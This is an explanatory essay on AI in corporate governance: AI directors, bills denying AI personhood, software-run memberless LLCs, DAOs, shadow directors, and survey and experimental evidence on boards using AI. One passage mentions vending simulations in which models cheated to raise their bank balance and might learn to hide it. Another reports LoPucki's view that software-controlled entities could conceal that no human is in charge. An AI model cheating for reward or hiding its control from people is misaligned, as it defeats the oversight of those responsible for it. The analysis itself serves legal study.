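Florian Möslein (2018), in *Robots in the Boardroom*, distinguishes software that assists directors, software that works alongside them and software that decides alone. He argues that company law as a whole presupposes human decision-makers. A legislature that let software decide alone would have to change the rule on eligibility and, with more difficulty, the rules on duties, liability and removal.

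It isn't clear what a company would gain by giving a program a seat on its board, since a program can advise directors, or even block their investments, without one. The case for giving it a vote would be stronger if AI judgement became so much better than human judgement that directors did harm whenever they overruled it.

A more practical reform would allow companies, rather than software, to be directors. Stephen Bainbridge argues on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) that limiting boards to natural persons prevents a useful experiment. He and Todd Henderson, a law professor at Chicago, propose "Board Service Providers", firms that would serve on a company's board or, ideally, replace its individual directors. Such a firm could employ specialists and use any amount of AI. Unlike a program, it would have money to pay damages and a reputation to protect.

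Under their proposal, a firm with few assets could shield the people inside it from liability, which is the weakness that worried the British government. France deals with this by making a named human, the permanent representative, liable along with the firm. A provider with such a representative, enough capital and good software would offer most of what supporters of AI directors want, and shareholders would still have somebody to sue.

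### American bills against AI directors and AI personhood

Several American states have been moving in the opposite direction. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thad Claggett introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or partnership and would void any such appointment. This would change little for directors, because American company laws already generally require them to be human, but it would remove the freedom that laws like Delaware's give companies in choosing officers.

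The bill's definition of AI is broad enough to include software that follows fixed rules, so even the first version of VITAL would probably qualify. An observer without a vote probably would not hold a "similar role". The bill sets no specific penalty for appointing an AI, and voiding an AI's title doesn't stop it from making decisions. If Andon Market were in Ohio, its owner could stop calling Luna the manager and still let it choose what to stock. But the bill does make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm from its "operation, output, or recommendation", whether or not the system has a title.

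The bill is unlikely to become law this year. A House committee heard it three times in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The Alliance for Secure AI spoke for it, and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, spoke against it. By April 2026 the committee had not reported it to the full House. Ford (2026), in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*, describes eight AI bills still waiting in the same committee in November. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, likewise expects none of them to pass in time. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the two-year session, so Claggett would have to introduce this one again.

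Missouri considered a nearly identical ban. A House committee approved it 10–0, and nobody spoke against it at the hearing, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*. It died when the legislature adjourned in May 2026, as a version from the previous year had. According to the legislative tracker ungovr, Missouri's broader AI bills failed because of pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal money for rural broadband.

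States have had more success with laws that deny AI legal personhood without mentioning company directors or officers. Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

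AI chief executives helped motivate the Tennessee law. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives, "including at a major international company". This may refer to Mika or Tang Yu. The new law would presumably prevent either from holding an office reserved for a person, but it does not expressly ban giving them the title of chief executive in a press release.

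Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, was more concerned about liability. He wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. No company can literally do this now, because a program cannot be a defendant. The bill would mainly stop a court or agency from changing that later.

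In some states, AI was a late addition to disputes over legal rights for nature. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024, a state legislator proposed denying legal status to a list of nonhuman things that included AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

The Regulatory Review objects that these measures settle the question of AI personhood permanently, although scientists do not yet know whether AI could become conscious. It recommends an expiry date, perhaps after ten years, so that legislators must re-examine the evidence. The measures are not strictly permanent, since any legislature can repeal its own statutes, but legislators rarely repeal a law that causes no obvious trouble.

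Consciousness is largely irrelevant to whether an AI system can sit on a company board. Companies are legal persons, and almost nobody thinks they have feelings. A legislature could exclude an AI system it believed was conscious because the system had no money to pay damages, or admit one it believed felt nothing because it was useful. Ohio's bill declares AI systems "nonsentient" and also voids their appointments, but the ban would work just as well without the declaration.

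## Can software run a company behind a human or corporate director?

Software can already run a company if the people legally entitled to make the company's decisions always follow its recommendations, but they can stop whenever they like. Several lawyers have described structures that would make it harder for humans to take back control. The most extreme would leave a company with no human owner, director or manager.

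### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, bases his proposal on the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form. An LLC protects its owners from its debts, as a corporation does, but it doesn't need a board, so the rule that directors must be natural persons doesn't apply. Its owners, called members, set the rules for running it in a private contract called the operating agreement.

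Suppose a programmer has written software that manages a network of vending machines. Under the method that Bayern sets out in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), she would take four steps:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
3. She transfers the machines, and any rights in the software, to the LLC.
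4. She gives up her membership.

If this works, the LLC continues to exist although nobody owns it. The software controls the LLC without becoming a legal person itself. When the software orders crisps, the buyer is the LLC, which is a legal person, so the supplier can sue it over an unpaid bill.

The method relies on the idea that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output, as Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016). Many leases already do this on a small scale by raising the rent in line with a published price index, without anyone approving each increase. The software could therefore be very simple, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit usually loses.

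A founder might give a business away like this for the same reasons people set up charities. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggests that an ownerless vending network could charge less because it wouldn't have to make a profit. He started from Bitcoin because it lets software hold and spend money without a bank. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before they open an account, so a memberless LLC might well depend on such a currency.

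### Would courts allow it?

Matthew Scherer, the main critic of the proposal, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He relies partly on New York's statute, which defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Other state laws describe LLCs as managed either by members or by managers. According to Bayern, Scherer also expects courts to reject a company controlled by software as an absurd result that no legislature intended.

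Bayern replies that a definition shouldn't override a statute's detailed rules. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section lets an LLC go without members for 180 days or another period set by its operating agreement. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but the statute doesn't list this among the rules that an operating agreement can't change. Virginia even lets people form an LLC with no members, and sets no default time limit.

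Bayern seems right about the definitions, but these provisions mostly deal with temporary gaps and don't show that an LLC can do without members indefinitely. New York's rule gives a dead owner's representative time to take over, and Virginia's allows lawyers to prepare companies and keep them until a client needs one. Bayern accepts that a company kept for a future client differs from a working business run by software. A judge could reasonably decide that a "period" has to end. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that German lawyers have debated memberless companies since 1915, and that most think such companies can exist only briefly before dissolution.

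Bayern's practical argument is stronger. He imagines an LLC, controlled by a robot, that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. It is hard to say which of their rights the company has violated, or why the seller should get the house back. Even if a court dissolved the LLC, it would remain a legal person while somebody sold its property and paid its debts, which can take years. But the company in this example has harmed nobody. A cheated customer or an unpaid supplier would have an obvious reason to sue, and the state could seek to dissolve the company too.

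### Owners who cannot interfere

Bayern has two other designs that avoid the argument about members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has an owner, but neither has a human behind it. In Delaware, a company cannot vote its shares in a corporation that controls it, which prevents a similar arrangement between corporations. LLC statutes usually have no such rule. Bayern writes that Scherer appears to accept that such arrangements would work in practice.

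The other design keeps human members but makes it almost impossible for them to act. The founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to approve any new decision or change to the operating agreement, so eleven refusals would block either. To be safe, the founder could also pay 20 members to promise to always vote no. Four friends who support the project could get much the same result by requiring a unanimous vote and promising each other not to interfere.

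Bayern asked on Oxford Law Blogs whether an LLC with thousands of powerless members is really different from one with none. There is little difference if the members are a thousand strangers. Four friends, however, could still agree to stop the software if it began to defraud customers, and a court could question them and order them to act. A single member would have even more control because she could rewrite the operating agreement whenever she liked, so the software would have effective authority only as long as she chose not to intervene.

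If one state accepts any of these designs, an LLC registered there can generally use it to do business in the other states, because under American law the state where a company is registered governs its internal affairs.

### Algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's legal argument but considers the result dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki uses the title term for legal entities that no human controls, and argues that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of entity in most countries.

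LoPucki expects companies run by software to do best in crime, because software cannot be imprisoned and does not fear capture. The software could use the company's name to make contracts, hire people and build up wealth while hiding that no human was in charge.

LoPucki also doubts that governments could prevent this. American states compete for registration fees, which discourages strict rules, and a company can move if one state tightens its law. The states know little about who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 by requiring many companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

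The claim about most countries is less convincing. Britain has its rule on human directors, and Swiss law requires the managing officers of an LLC to be human. A Swiss foundation needs a board of human trustees and is under permanent government supervision, although it looks suitable because it has no members. Software could make all the decisions in these organisations, but humans would still have the legal right to overrule it.

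Bayern and colleagues found that Britain's limited liability partnership comes closest to the American LLC. It has no board, and its only two members can be companies, which could agree to adopt the software's decisions as the partnership's own. If the members are British companies, though, each must have a human director. Both members could leave at the same time, but the partnership probably wouldn't last long without them, because a creditor could ask a court to close it and nobody could sign its accounts.

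LoPucki's argument about crime has another weakness. A founder who intends to break the law can invent a member and put a false name in the operating agreement, which outsiders rarely see. A ban on memberless LLCs would therefore mainly stop honest founders. Those founders are already liable for their own negligence, for example if they program and release a dangerous system, because an LLC only protects its members from the company's debts.

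LoPucki (2018) wrote in *Algorithmic entities* that legal scholars agreed anyone could legally put an algorithm in control of a company. This overstated the agreement, since Scherer had been arguing against Bayern's method since 2017.

### Wyoming's law on algorithmic management

Wyoming was the first American state to provide for management by algorithm in a law on decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), such as the Arthouse Spirits group that Mika served. A court could treat a DAO without a recognised legal form as a general partnership, which would make its members personally liable for its debts. Wyoming's legislature responded by extending the state's LLC law to DAOs, as Dilendorf and Tabba explain in *DAO Lawyers* (2021).

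The law, which took effect in July 2021, gave management of a DAO to its members "if member managed, or the smart contract, if algorithmically managed". A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and carries out set instructions when certain conditions are met. The law still required a DAO to have at least one member when it formed, and required an algorithmically managed DAO to use smart contracts that somebody could update.

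In 2022 the Wyoming legislature changed the law to give authority over a DAO's management to its "members or the members and any applicable smart contracts". Software can therefore share in managing a DAO, but the law no longer gives it sole authority.

Even the original version probably gave software less power than it seemed to. A typical smart contract counts votes, as a company secretary might, and releases money if a proposal passes. The people who vote, or who write the proposals, decide what happens. Anyone who can update the contract may have more power than either group. American CryptoFed, the first DAO to register under the law, had a former mayor of Cheyenne as its chief executive.

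AI agents could change this by voting. Members often vote with digital tokens, and a smart contract can check that a voter holds a token but not that the voter is human. The online essay *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* asks what happens if most of a company's voters are "digital minds", and whether they could elect another one to run it. People who own tokens and have told agents to vote on their behalf can still withdraw that instruction. But if nobody pays attention to how the agents vote, software could control the organisation without any change to its rules.

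### A firm in the director's seat

In *Outsourcing the Board* (2018), Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson propose that companies hire a firm, which they call a board service provider, to serve as the board. The firm would decide which of its people work on each question. It could also leave most of the work to an AI model while still serving as the board.

Shareholders might find it hard to tell how much a provider's staff contribute. If the provider serves 200 companies for a fixed annual fee, every hour an employee spends checking the model's recommendations reduces the provider's profit. Competition between providers would lower fees and increase the temptation to skip these checks. But a provider has more to lose from a bad decision than a lone director who earns a small fee, so it has a better reason to check.

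Delaware requires directors to be natural persons, which excludes such a firm, but in Britain it could take every board seat except one. The human in the remaining seat might have the legal power to object but little influence, since the firm would have more votes and would probably write the board papers.

### Nominee, de facto and shadow directors

An ordinary company can put software in charge by appointing a nominee director, a registered director who acts on someone else's behalf or follows their wishes. Investors often choose nominees to represent them on boards. The owner of a small British company could pay one person to serve as its only director and approve whatever a program recommends.

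Appointing a human nominee would satisfy section 155, but he would still have a duty to the company to exercise his own judgement. New directors in Britain have had to verify their identity since November 2025, so the authorities can be fairly confident that a nominee is a real person, but not that he reads what he signs.

English law also covers people who act as directors without a valid appointment. A de facto director does a director's work openly, for example by voting at board meetings. A shadow director usually stays off the board and tells its members what to do. Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as a person on whose "directions or instructions the directors of the company are accustomed to act". There must be a pattern of following the person's instructions, rather than a single instance, and usually a majority of the board has to follow them.

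The leading case on shadow directors is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, reported in 2001. The government wanted to ban two men from being directors after a travel company failed. Neither sat on its board, and both described themselves as advisers. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal held that they were shadow directors. It said the law is meant to identify people with "real influence" over a company's affairs. Their influence doesn't have to cover everything the company does, and the directors don't have to give up their own judgment. Advice can count as an instruction if the board regularly acts on it.

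A program cannot be a shadow director, even if it looks very much like one by that test because a board always follows its recommendations. Section 251 applies only to a "person", which in British statutes includes companies and other organisations but not software. A program cannot be a de facto director for the same reason.

The people behind an AI program might be shadow directors. Suppose a consultancy chooses the data for a company's AI system, writes its instructions, and sends the board draft decisions each month. The directors have adopted every draft for two years without discussion. The consultancy would have a lot of influence over the company, and a court could well decide that it was a shadow director. It would then risk some of the same penalties as an appointed director, including liability for losses if it let the company keep trading when insolvency was unavoidable.

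The consultancy could reply that it only gave professional advice, which section 251 exempts so that a board can follow its lawyer or accountant without turning them into directors. The exemption would help a consultancy that answered questions from the board, but probably not one that set the agenda and drafted the answers as well. The consultancy might also argue that it gave no instruction, because none of its staff read the recommendations before the board did. English courts don't seem to have ruled on this argument, but accepting it would reward the consultancy for not checking its own system.

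A company that supplies a general-purpose language model is much less likely to be a shadow director. It sells the same model to thousands of customers, never sees the board papers, and doesn't know what the board is deciding. The strongest candidate is often someone inside the company. If the founder writes the prompts and the directors approve whatever the software produces, the directors are accustomed to acting on the founder's wishes, expressed through the software.

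Corporate directors make it harder to hold individuals responsible. In 2010, the UK Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that a man named Holland was not a de facto director of 42 companies. He ran the company that was their only director. The majority held that he had acted only as that company's director. The staff of a board service provider might use the same defence, although the provider itself would still be liable.

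### Which of these structures exist?

Nominee directors are common, and English courts have dealt with many shadow directors, all of them people or organisations. Britain also has firms that supply companies to act as directors, mainly for small businesses. Wyoming has registered DAOs. No board service provider of the kind Bainbridge and Henderson describe has yet replaced the board of a large public company.

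The memberless LLC is still mostly theoretical. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), Bayern insisted that his ideas "already work today". But there is no well-known example of a business operating this way for long, and no court appears to have approved one. Somebody may have formed one without public notice, since operating agreements are private and a company that pays its bills attracts little attention.

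More recent proposals keep some humans involved. Arbel (2026) proposes "A-corps", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The companies would own the computing power and other resources that the systems need, so the systems would have a reason to avoid fines and lawsuits. The vending simulations offer some support for this, because models that cheated to increase their bank balance might stop if cheating reliably reduced it, although they might also get better at hiding the cheating. Brensing (2026) proposes a form of legal personhood for AI and reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

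Andon Market, the shop that Luna manages, already resembles an A-corp. But Andon Labs can overrule Luna, whereas the founder Bayern describes would have given up that power.

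## How far do boards rely on AI for analysis, and does it sway their decisions?

Most directors who use AI ask a chatbot to summarise the board papers or suggest questions, then vote at the meeting as usual, with no unusual legal structure or public announcement. Surveys suggest that most directors of American public companies did something like this in 2026. It is much less clear whether this changes what boards decide, and the best evidence comes from experiments with executives and consultants outside the boardroom.

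### How many directors use AI?

Published figures range from 35% to 92%, largely because the surveys put different questions to different people.

The highest figures come from directors reporting on their own use. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports that 82% of 104 directors of American public companies had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. With so few respondents, the 82% could easily be off by seven points either way, but the 16-point rise is probably real. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) puts the share of directors using AI at 92%, up from 69% nine months earlier. Its 531 respondents also included chief executives, company secretaries and administrators, and some of them served on nonprofit boards.

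The *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) by PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, asked directors of American public companies how their boards, rather than individual directors, were using AI and generative AI in oversight. Of the 556 who answered, 65% said their board had not integrated either. The share reporting some use then rose from 35% to 40%, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026).

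Another accounting and consulting firm, Deloitte, worked with the Society for Corporate Governance to survey people who manage board procedure, mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers. *Board use of AI* (2026) covers 92 public and 14 private companies. Respondents were asked whether, to their knowledge, the board or its committees had used AI for various meeting-related tasks in the past six months. Among public companies, 71% of respondents didn't know, and no more than 21% reported AI use for any one task. Nearly half (47%) said their company did not expressly support AI in board work, which does not necessarily mean the company banned it.

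These results could all be accurate. A director who runs her board papers through ChatGPT at home counts as a user in OnBoard's survey. She might still tell PwC that her board hasn't integrated AI, because the board never made a decision about it, and her company secretary might not know that she uses it. If 82% of directors use AI, a typical board of nine has about seven users, and it could still truthfully tell PwC that it hasn't integrated AI.

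The sponsors' interests may also matter, because OnBoard and Diligent, a partner in the survey that Nolen describes, both sell board software. Both companies draw attention to directors who use public chatbots without a policy, which helps to sell their products. In Nolen's survey, 49% of directors had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case of anyone putting board materials into an unapproved tool. Directors may use public tools mostly for background research, or they may not know what their colleagues upload.

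Board Intelligence, a third seller of board software, surveyed 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs at organisations with revenues above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) reports that 84% said their boards had discussed which decisions should remain human-led and which should be AI-led. Birchall puts the share whose boards were actively reviewing this at 49%. According to *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026), another 34% had discussed AI without formally proposing changes, and 15% had left any action to management.

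Chandler describes the 49% as having reached the "implementation stage", but a board can review which decisions people should keep without handing any to AI. It is also unclear whose decisions the respondents had in mind. Jørgensen (2026) refers to "board decisions" in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, while Pantelides and Birchall write only "decisions", which could include which customers get a loan. The option of leaving the matter to management fits the broader meaning better. Many boards also discuss technologies they don't use. In the same survey, 98% of respondents said quantum computing had come up at board level in some form.

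The National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* found that more than 62% of directors set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. This measures interest in AI as a subject for oversight, and a board can discuss the company's AI strategy without using AI for its own analysis.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
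|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard, 2026 | Directors, including some from nonprofits | Own use for board work in six months | 92% |
| Nolen, 2026 | 104 directors of American public companies | Own use for board work in six months | 82% |
| PwC, 2026 | Directors | Use of AI in their oversight role | 40% |
| Deloitte, 2026 | 73 governance staff at public companies | Unsure whether the board used AI for meeting tasks | 71% |
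| Pantelides, 2026 | 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs | Board has discussed human-led and AI-led decisions | 84% |

### What do directors use it for?

Boards use AI mostly to prepare for meetings. Among AI users on the boards of commercial organisations, OnBoard found that 62% had used it to summarise materials, 46% for research or data analysis, and 39% to anticipate the board's questions. On nonprofit boards the most common use was preparing minutes, probably because directors of small charities often do the secretary's job too. Nolen found that far fewer directors used AI for summaries, about 30% of all directors, perhaps because directors of listed companies are more careful with confidential papers.

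Fewer boards used AI for tasks closer to the decision itself, at least in 2025. In PwC's survey that year, 23% of directors said their boards used it to keep up with trends, 12% to evaluate the company's performance, and 6% to test strategy.

Few companies have said publicly that their boards use AI. The best-known example in Britain is Lloyds Banking Group, which began testing an AI agent from Board Intelligence in April 2026. Senior executives and directors use it to review confidential material, prepare for meetings and check their decisions for bias, according to Retail Banker International. For now, it mainly helps executives prepare. Board Intelligence says it trained the agent to help with finance, cybersecurity, sustainability and acquisitions. Quinn, in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, adds risk and compliance to its intended tasks.

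Suppose a bank's managers propose to buy a small payments company. An agent of this kind could first reduce 200 pages of papers to two, but a director who stopped there would get only a shorter version of management's argument. The agent could then list the assumptions behind the price, such as 15% growth a year, and compare them with the forecasts in earlier proposals. Next, it could draft questions for management, such as why this company should grow at 15% when its rivals grow at 8%. Finally, it could write the strongest case against the purchase.

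Some boards already do this last step. Birchall reports that a director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks AI to argue against every deal, and a chief executive elsewhere has it play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake and campaigns for change. Brian Stafford, the head of Diligent, says this spares directors an awkward argument with colleagues. But if the software opposes every deal, directors can't use its opposition to identify the bad ones. They have to judge each objection on its merits, and may get used to ignoring them all.

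Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards had reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. AI would have the most control over the result here, since an evenly divided board needs only one person to change their mind. But McEnteggart says boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes.

Lloyds' agent may eventually take part in board meetings. Pippa Begg, the chief executive of Board Intelligence, imagines it interrupting directors to disagree or warn them of a trap. She considers giving AI a formal vote a "dangerous leap", but VITAL's reported veto suggests that software can have a lot of influence without a formal vote.

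### How can a summary shape a decision?

When software condenses a 200-page document into two pages, it leaves out nearly everything and selects what the director reads. She can check the summary's claims against the original, but she can't notice a missing warning unless she reads the original herself.

Relying on the same AI summary can make a board worse at spotting problems, even if the software is better at it than any one director. Suppose page 140 of the board papers mentions that the payments company's largest customer may leave. Eight directors skim the papers separately, and each has a 20% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Now suppose all eight instead read the same AI summary, which has a 60% chance of including the warning. The summary is three times as likely as any one director to catch the warning, but the board's chance of learning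 of it has fallen from 83% to 60%.

The example overstates how well human directors would do, because real directors tend to skip the same dull appendix, so their oversights are not independent. It still suggests that a board benefits when directors use different tools, ask different questions or divide the original papers among themselves.

The way a summary presents the options can also affect which ones directors consider. Management's paper might offer a choice between buying the payments company now and losing it to a rival. If the summary repeats that choice, directors may never consider waiting six months, forming a partnership or offering less. Software could suggest these alternatives, but usually only if asked. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), the finance professor Clifton Green found that language models, like humans, show framing effects,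 meaning their answers change with how the same information is presented.

An AI tool's analysis also depends on its instructions. "Summarise this proposal and its benefits" and "list the ways this purchase could lose money" will produce very different results from the same papers. A director who types the instruction herself knows what she asked for, but if the company provides the tool, the supplier or the company secretary may have written standing instructions that she never sees.

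Such instructions can affect people's opinions as well as what they read. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted towards that side. The participants were not directors and had no money at stake, but they were writing their own text, which takes more thought than reading a summary.

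AI may have shaped board papers before directors open them. Comments from respondents to Deloitte's survey suggest that managers or governance staff preparing board materials accounted for some of the reported use. A manager might use AI to expand ten points into a 30-page paper, which a director then uses AI to reduce to ten points. The director's points may differ from the manager's, and possibly nobody has read the full paper closely. Only 8% of the public companies in the survey expected directors to have a human review AI output, verify its sources or check its accuracy.

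### Does AI advice change executives' judgement?

Directors' accounts suggest that AI has changed their preparation more than their decisions. When OnBoard asked how AI had improved board effectiveness, 50% of respondents cited more efficient preparation of materials and 43% cited better minutes. Only 21% mentioned better insights, 14% better scenario planning and 7% better identification of risks. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, so a director who adopts a chatbot's view of a deal may remember it as her own.

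Experiments can avoid this problem by recording what people think before and after they get advice. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, which researchers at IMD, a Swiss business school, ran with more than 300 managers and executives. The researchers showed everyone a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, which had risen steeply. Each participant privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the share in small groups without AI, and the rest to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then made a second forecast.

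The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. Assignment was random and the two groups had started with similar expectations, so the $7.31 difference is good evidence that the source of advice changed their judgement. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' second forecasts proved more accurate.

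The result about accuracy is weaker than the one about optimism because all the forecasts, though made by hundreds of people, were for one share on one date. Suppose both groups had begun with an average forecast of $140. After the advice, the ChatGPT users would have averaged $145.11 and the peer groups $137.80. The peer groups would have been closer if the price had ended at $135, but the ChatGPT users would have been closer if it had ended at $150. Finding out whether such optimism usually does harm would require repeating the experiment with many shares, in good months and bad.

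*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. Individual shares tend to reverse their recent movements, but the models predicted that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and their ranges of possible results were too narrow. Green reported in a talk at Markus' Academy that more careful instructions only modestly reduced the models' tendency to follow trends, even though the models knew the relevant theories of human bias.

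This counts against the claim, made by both Begg and McEnteggart, that AI makes decisions less biased. Software may well avoid some human biases, but when a board is already too excited about a fast-growing target, its software's analysis could also be too optimistic.

The IMD researchers also concluded that ChatGPT had made executives overconfident. Their evidence was that the executives became more likely to give forecasts with decimals. This is a doubtful measure of confidence, because a participant who copied $143.75 from the screen would count as overconfident even if he had little faith in the number.

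Part of the difference may also come from discussion rather than AI, because the ChatGPT users worked alone and the others worked together. The researchers recommend consulting ChatGPT and then talking, which seems sensible and is roughly what happens on a board, but no group in their experiment did this. Their version of ChatGPT also lacked current market data, which AI tools can now look up.

An earlier experiment used a task closer to a board's work. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 Boston Consulting Group employees, some of whom could use the language model GPT-4. One task, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, was to make a recommendation to a chief executive based on financial data and interviews. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer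 than those without it. But on tasks that suited GPT-4, it helped consultants work faster and produce better work.

The consultants couldn't easily tell one sort of task from the other. Directors have the same problem with any adviser, but a human expert will often admit that a question is outside their field, while GPT-4 wrote just as fluently when it was wrong. The models of 2026 make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which should reduce the harm from following them, though people may check a tool less carefully when it is usually right.

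None of these experiments involved a real board. Directors usually have several days to read a proposal, can question the managers behind it, and have to answer for the result, which may make them harder to sway. But a part-time director with 200 pages to read has more reason to defer to the AI than an executive with a single chart. The experiments show that AI advice can change the judgement of experienced business people, but not how often it has changed a board's vote.

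### Does AI make directors less dependent on management?

Supporters of AI in the boardroom argue that directors already defer too much to management. Jørgensen points out that boards have relied on managers to decide what information directors receive, and argues that AI gives directors analytical abilities once concentrated in management. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which profits if boards accept this argument, but many directors do seem to want this kind of help. In PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026), 82% of directors saw room to improve board materials, and 81% said their boards could challenge management more effectively on strategy.

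The argument is strongest when directors have the information but lack the time to study it. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning implies that anything that makes study easier should give a board more effective authority. Software can compare a forecast on page 12 with a footnote on page 140, or this year's plan with the last five. It can also bring in information that management did not supply, such as rivals' published accounts. McEnteggart says one director she has known for years has begun asking questions they would never have asked before.

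AI is weaker when managers have left something out. Suppose they report that a new factory will open in June. AI could find that the last three factories opened late, which is a good reason to ask about this one. But it couldn't know that the main contractor walked off the site yesterday unless that was in a document it could search.

Managers can use AI too. At Lloyds, executives have so far been the main users, and like Kirin's managers they could test a proposal on the software before the board sees it. According to Stafford, some executives are also experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. A chief executive with a good replica of her most sceptical director could try out five versions of a proposal and bring the board the one that worked. This might improve the proposal if she fixed its problems instead of just rewording them, but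 the board would depend on her at least as much as before.

Executives don't seem worried about losing control. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 99% of executives thought that boards should use AI for oversight. Many presumably just want directors to come better prepared. Stafford also told Birchall about a chief executive who half-joked about replacing a couple of directors with Diligent's software, and wanted it priced at half a director's pay to "make them nervous". Directors who fear that a chief executive will buy software to replace them are unlikely to become more independent of that chief executive.

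More scrutiny could also discourage managers from developing ideas. Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates put less effort into this when they expect their superiors to overrule them. If directors used AI to second-guess every proposal, managers might bring only safe ones. Most boards probably don't scrutinize management enough to cause this problem, given how many directors say they could challenge it more.

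Deferring to software instead of managers has its own risks. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers warned in Birchall's article that boards could fall into groupthink if they rely on a tool that few of their members understand, and asked how a director could test whether an algorithm is right. More than a third of the chief executives in BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) thought their board overestimated how far AI could replace human abilities, though chief executives have some interest in believing this.

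A director who reads only an AI summary of management's paper relies on managers for the information and on the software to choose which facts she sees. She is in a better position if she asks for page references and reads those pages, or uses the time saved to talk to staff and customers. OnBoard and Nolen report how many directors use AI to summarise board papers, but not how much of the originals those directors still read.

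## What may directors leave to software, and who answers for the result?

Directors may let software read, calculate and recommend, but under British and Delaware law they should still make up their own minds about decisions they do not delegate. If a decision goes wrong, the software is not legally liable. The company has to answer to anyone it harmed, and the directors may have to answer to the company.

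### Delegation, advice and surrender

Suppose a bank's board lets a program approve personal loans of up to £20,000. The board has delegated a task, but it still sets the limits, receives reports on how many loans go bad, and can take the power back. Boards have long delegated such work to branch managers, because no board could consider every loan.

If the same board uses a program to estimate what a payments company is worth, and the directors then decide whether to buy it, the board is taking advice.

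A board that votes to approve whatever a program recommends has given up the decision. This is riskier than open delegation, because a board that delegates openly has at least set limits and arranged to check the results.

The veto that VITAL reportedly held over investments at Deep Knowledge Ventures goes beyond advice but stops short of handing the whole decision to software. A British board could probably defend such a veto as an investment policy if it periodically reviewed whether the software's performance justified it.

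### The British duties

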